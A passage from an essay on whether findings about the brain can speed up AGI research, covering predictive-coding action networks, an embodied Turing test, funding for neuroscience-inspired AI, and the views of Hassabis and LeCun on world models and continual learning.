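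Some brain data fit this account. Newborn babies turn towards face-like patterns before they have had much chance to learn about faces. Siletti and colleagues also found a variety of neurons beneath the neocortex, as one would expect if many separate reactions had evolved there. But Byrnes's strict claim about the learning part is still a hypothesis, and Zador's emphasis on inherited wiring counts against it.

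Even if Byrnes is right, his division is less useful for building AGI quickly than it first seems. Engineers already write rewards by hand, for example by checking whether a program's answer is correct, and Astra explored ARC Prize's games without anyone first understanding human curiosity. Byrnes mainly wants to understand the social drives so that people can give a powerful AI something like human concern for others. The algorithm in the learning part would help with sample efficiency, but nobody has found it.

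### What predictive coding would add

Rao and colleagues make a more specific proposal. In a December 2025 paper, they suggest additions to language models that come from newer versions of predictive coding. The addition most relevant to physical skill is a separate network for actions.

The argument about actions starts from anatomy and recordings. Even the primary visual cortex sends signals to older centres that control movement. In mice, activity across almost the whole cortex reflects a movement before it happens. The brain also sends copies of its motor commands to sensory areas, so that they can anticipate what the movement will feel or look like. Rao and colleagues turn this into two functions for each area:

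next state = f(state, action)

action = π(state)

A program can use one part to predict what an action will do and another to choose an action. Feeding each part's output into the other lets the program simulate a sequence of steps before taking any. Current language models mostly use the same network for both. In small experiments, separating the two helped the predicting part transfer to new tasks.

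Their example is a shopper looking for a ripe avocado. A language model can write that an avocado is soft, but it has never pressed one and felt it give. They think learning from such actions would also make models less likely to state falsehoods, because the models could reject ideas that conflict with how the world behaves.

This is the clearest case of a proposed remedy based on brain data, but nobody has shown it working at the size of a modern language model. One of the problems it was meant to solve has also shrunk without it. Rao and colleagues cited ARC-AGI-2 as a test on which reasoning models generalize poorly, but seven months later Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4 per cent. Their point about touch and physical cause and effect is harder to dismiss, though a robotics company could collect that experience and train an ordinary network on it. Someone would have to train large models on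 the same data, with and without the separate action network, to learn whether the brain's arrangement matters.

### An artificial beaver

In 2023, Zador and colleagues proposed an embodied Turing test for AI, in which an artificial animal would have to behave in its surroundings as well as the real one does, instead of holding a conversation. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel might have to jump through trees. They suggested starting with simple animals and working up, because seeing and moving evolved long before language, which may build on those abilities.

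The test would expose weaknesses that written exams miss, but it does not specify how to pass. A company could pass it by trial and error in a simulator, without knowing anything about beavers' brains. In 2024, Diego Aldarondo and colleagues at Harvard and DeepMind did roughly this when they used reinforcement learning to train a network to move a simulated rat's body the way real rats had moved. The network's activity then predicted activity in the rats' brains better than measurements of the movements did. As with dopamine, the engineering came first and then helped the neuroscientists.

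### Who is paying?

The budget of the BRAIN Initiative, the main US federal programme for tools to study the brain, fell from $680 million in 2023 to $321 million in 2025. Most of that work has medical aims in any case.

Private funding has been growing. The Astera Institute, founded by the software entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, supports Byrnes and has recruited Doris Tsao to lead a neuroscience programme. Tsao is known for working out how monkeys' brains represent faces. The Thousand Brains Project, a non-profit, continues to develop Monty. Both organisations are trying to learn from the cortex, and neither has yet produced a system that competes with large language models.

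The largest sums go to companies that take looser inspiration from the brain. Flapping Airplanes, a laboratory that raised $180 million in January 2026, wants to train models on far less data. Its founders see the brain as proof that this is possible, but they are not trying to copy it. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has raised over a billion dollars. Investors are therefore willing to fund alternatives to simply enlarging language models, but very little of this money goes to work that depends on findings about neurons.

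### Hassabis and LeCun

Hassabis trained in neuroscience, so he has more reason than most engineers to expect help from it. He told Kantrowitz that AGI was five to ten years away and might need one or two more big breakthroughs, probably in continual learning, memory or long-term planning. He was sure that large models trained on broad data would be a key part of AGI, but he doubted whether they would be the only part.

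On memory, Hassabis said a model should store what is important and not everything, because "that's what the brain does." The comparison gives engineers a goal but no method, since he didn't explain how a brain decides what is important. When Kantrowitz asked how to make models learn continually, Hassabis talked about AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess and Go by playing itself, and whether its methods could be combined with large models. Those methods came from search and reinforcement learning, and he conceded that games are much easier than the real world.

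LeCun thinks language models are a dead end. In his view, a machine needs a world model, which predicts what would happen next given the current state of the world and an imagined action. A program with such a model can compare actions before choosing one. He would train the model on video and other sensor data, and have it predict an abstract description of the scene, because no program can predict details like the movement of every leaf in the wind.

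The world model has the same form as the first of Rao and colleagues' functions, but engineers didn't need to get it from the cortex. They have long controlled chemical plants and other machines by predicting the effects of possible actions and choosing the best one. LeCun often compares machines with young children and animals, which learn how objects behave without reading anything, but this argument relies only on the fact that brains can do it.

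His former laboratory at Meta tested the idea in 2025 with V-JEPA 2. The researchers trained it on more than a million hours of video, then on 62 hours of recordings from robot arms. It could plan how to pick up and move objects in laboratories it had not seen, and succeeded in 65 to 80 per cent of attempts. The result is promising for world models, but the system's sample efficiency is poor compared with a child's, since a four-year-old has been awake for only about 16,000 hours.

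LeCun's criticism of language models has also weakened since he said at Brown University that almost no AI agents could predict the outcome of their actions. Five months later, Astra was working out the rules of unfamiliar ARC Prize games and planning several moves ahead. Those games are far simpler than a kitchen, and LeCun may still be right about the physical world. But his remedy, like Hassabis's, is more engineering. He expects it to take a while, and said that at the very best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence.
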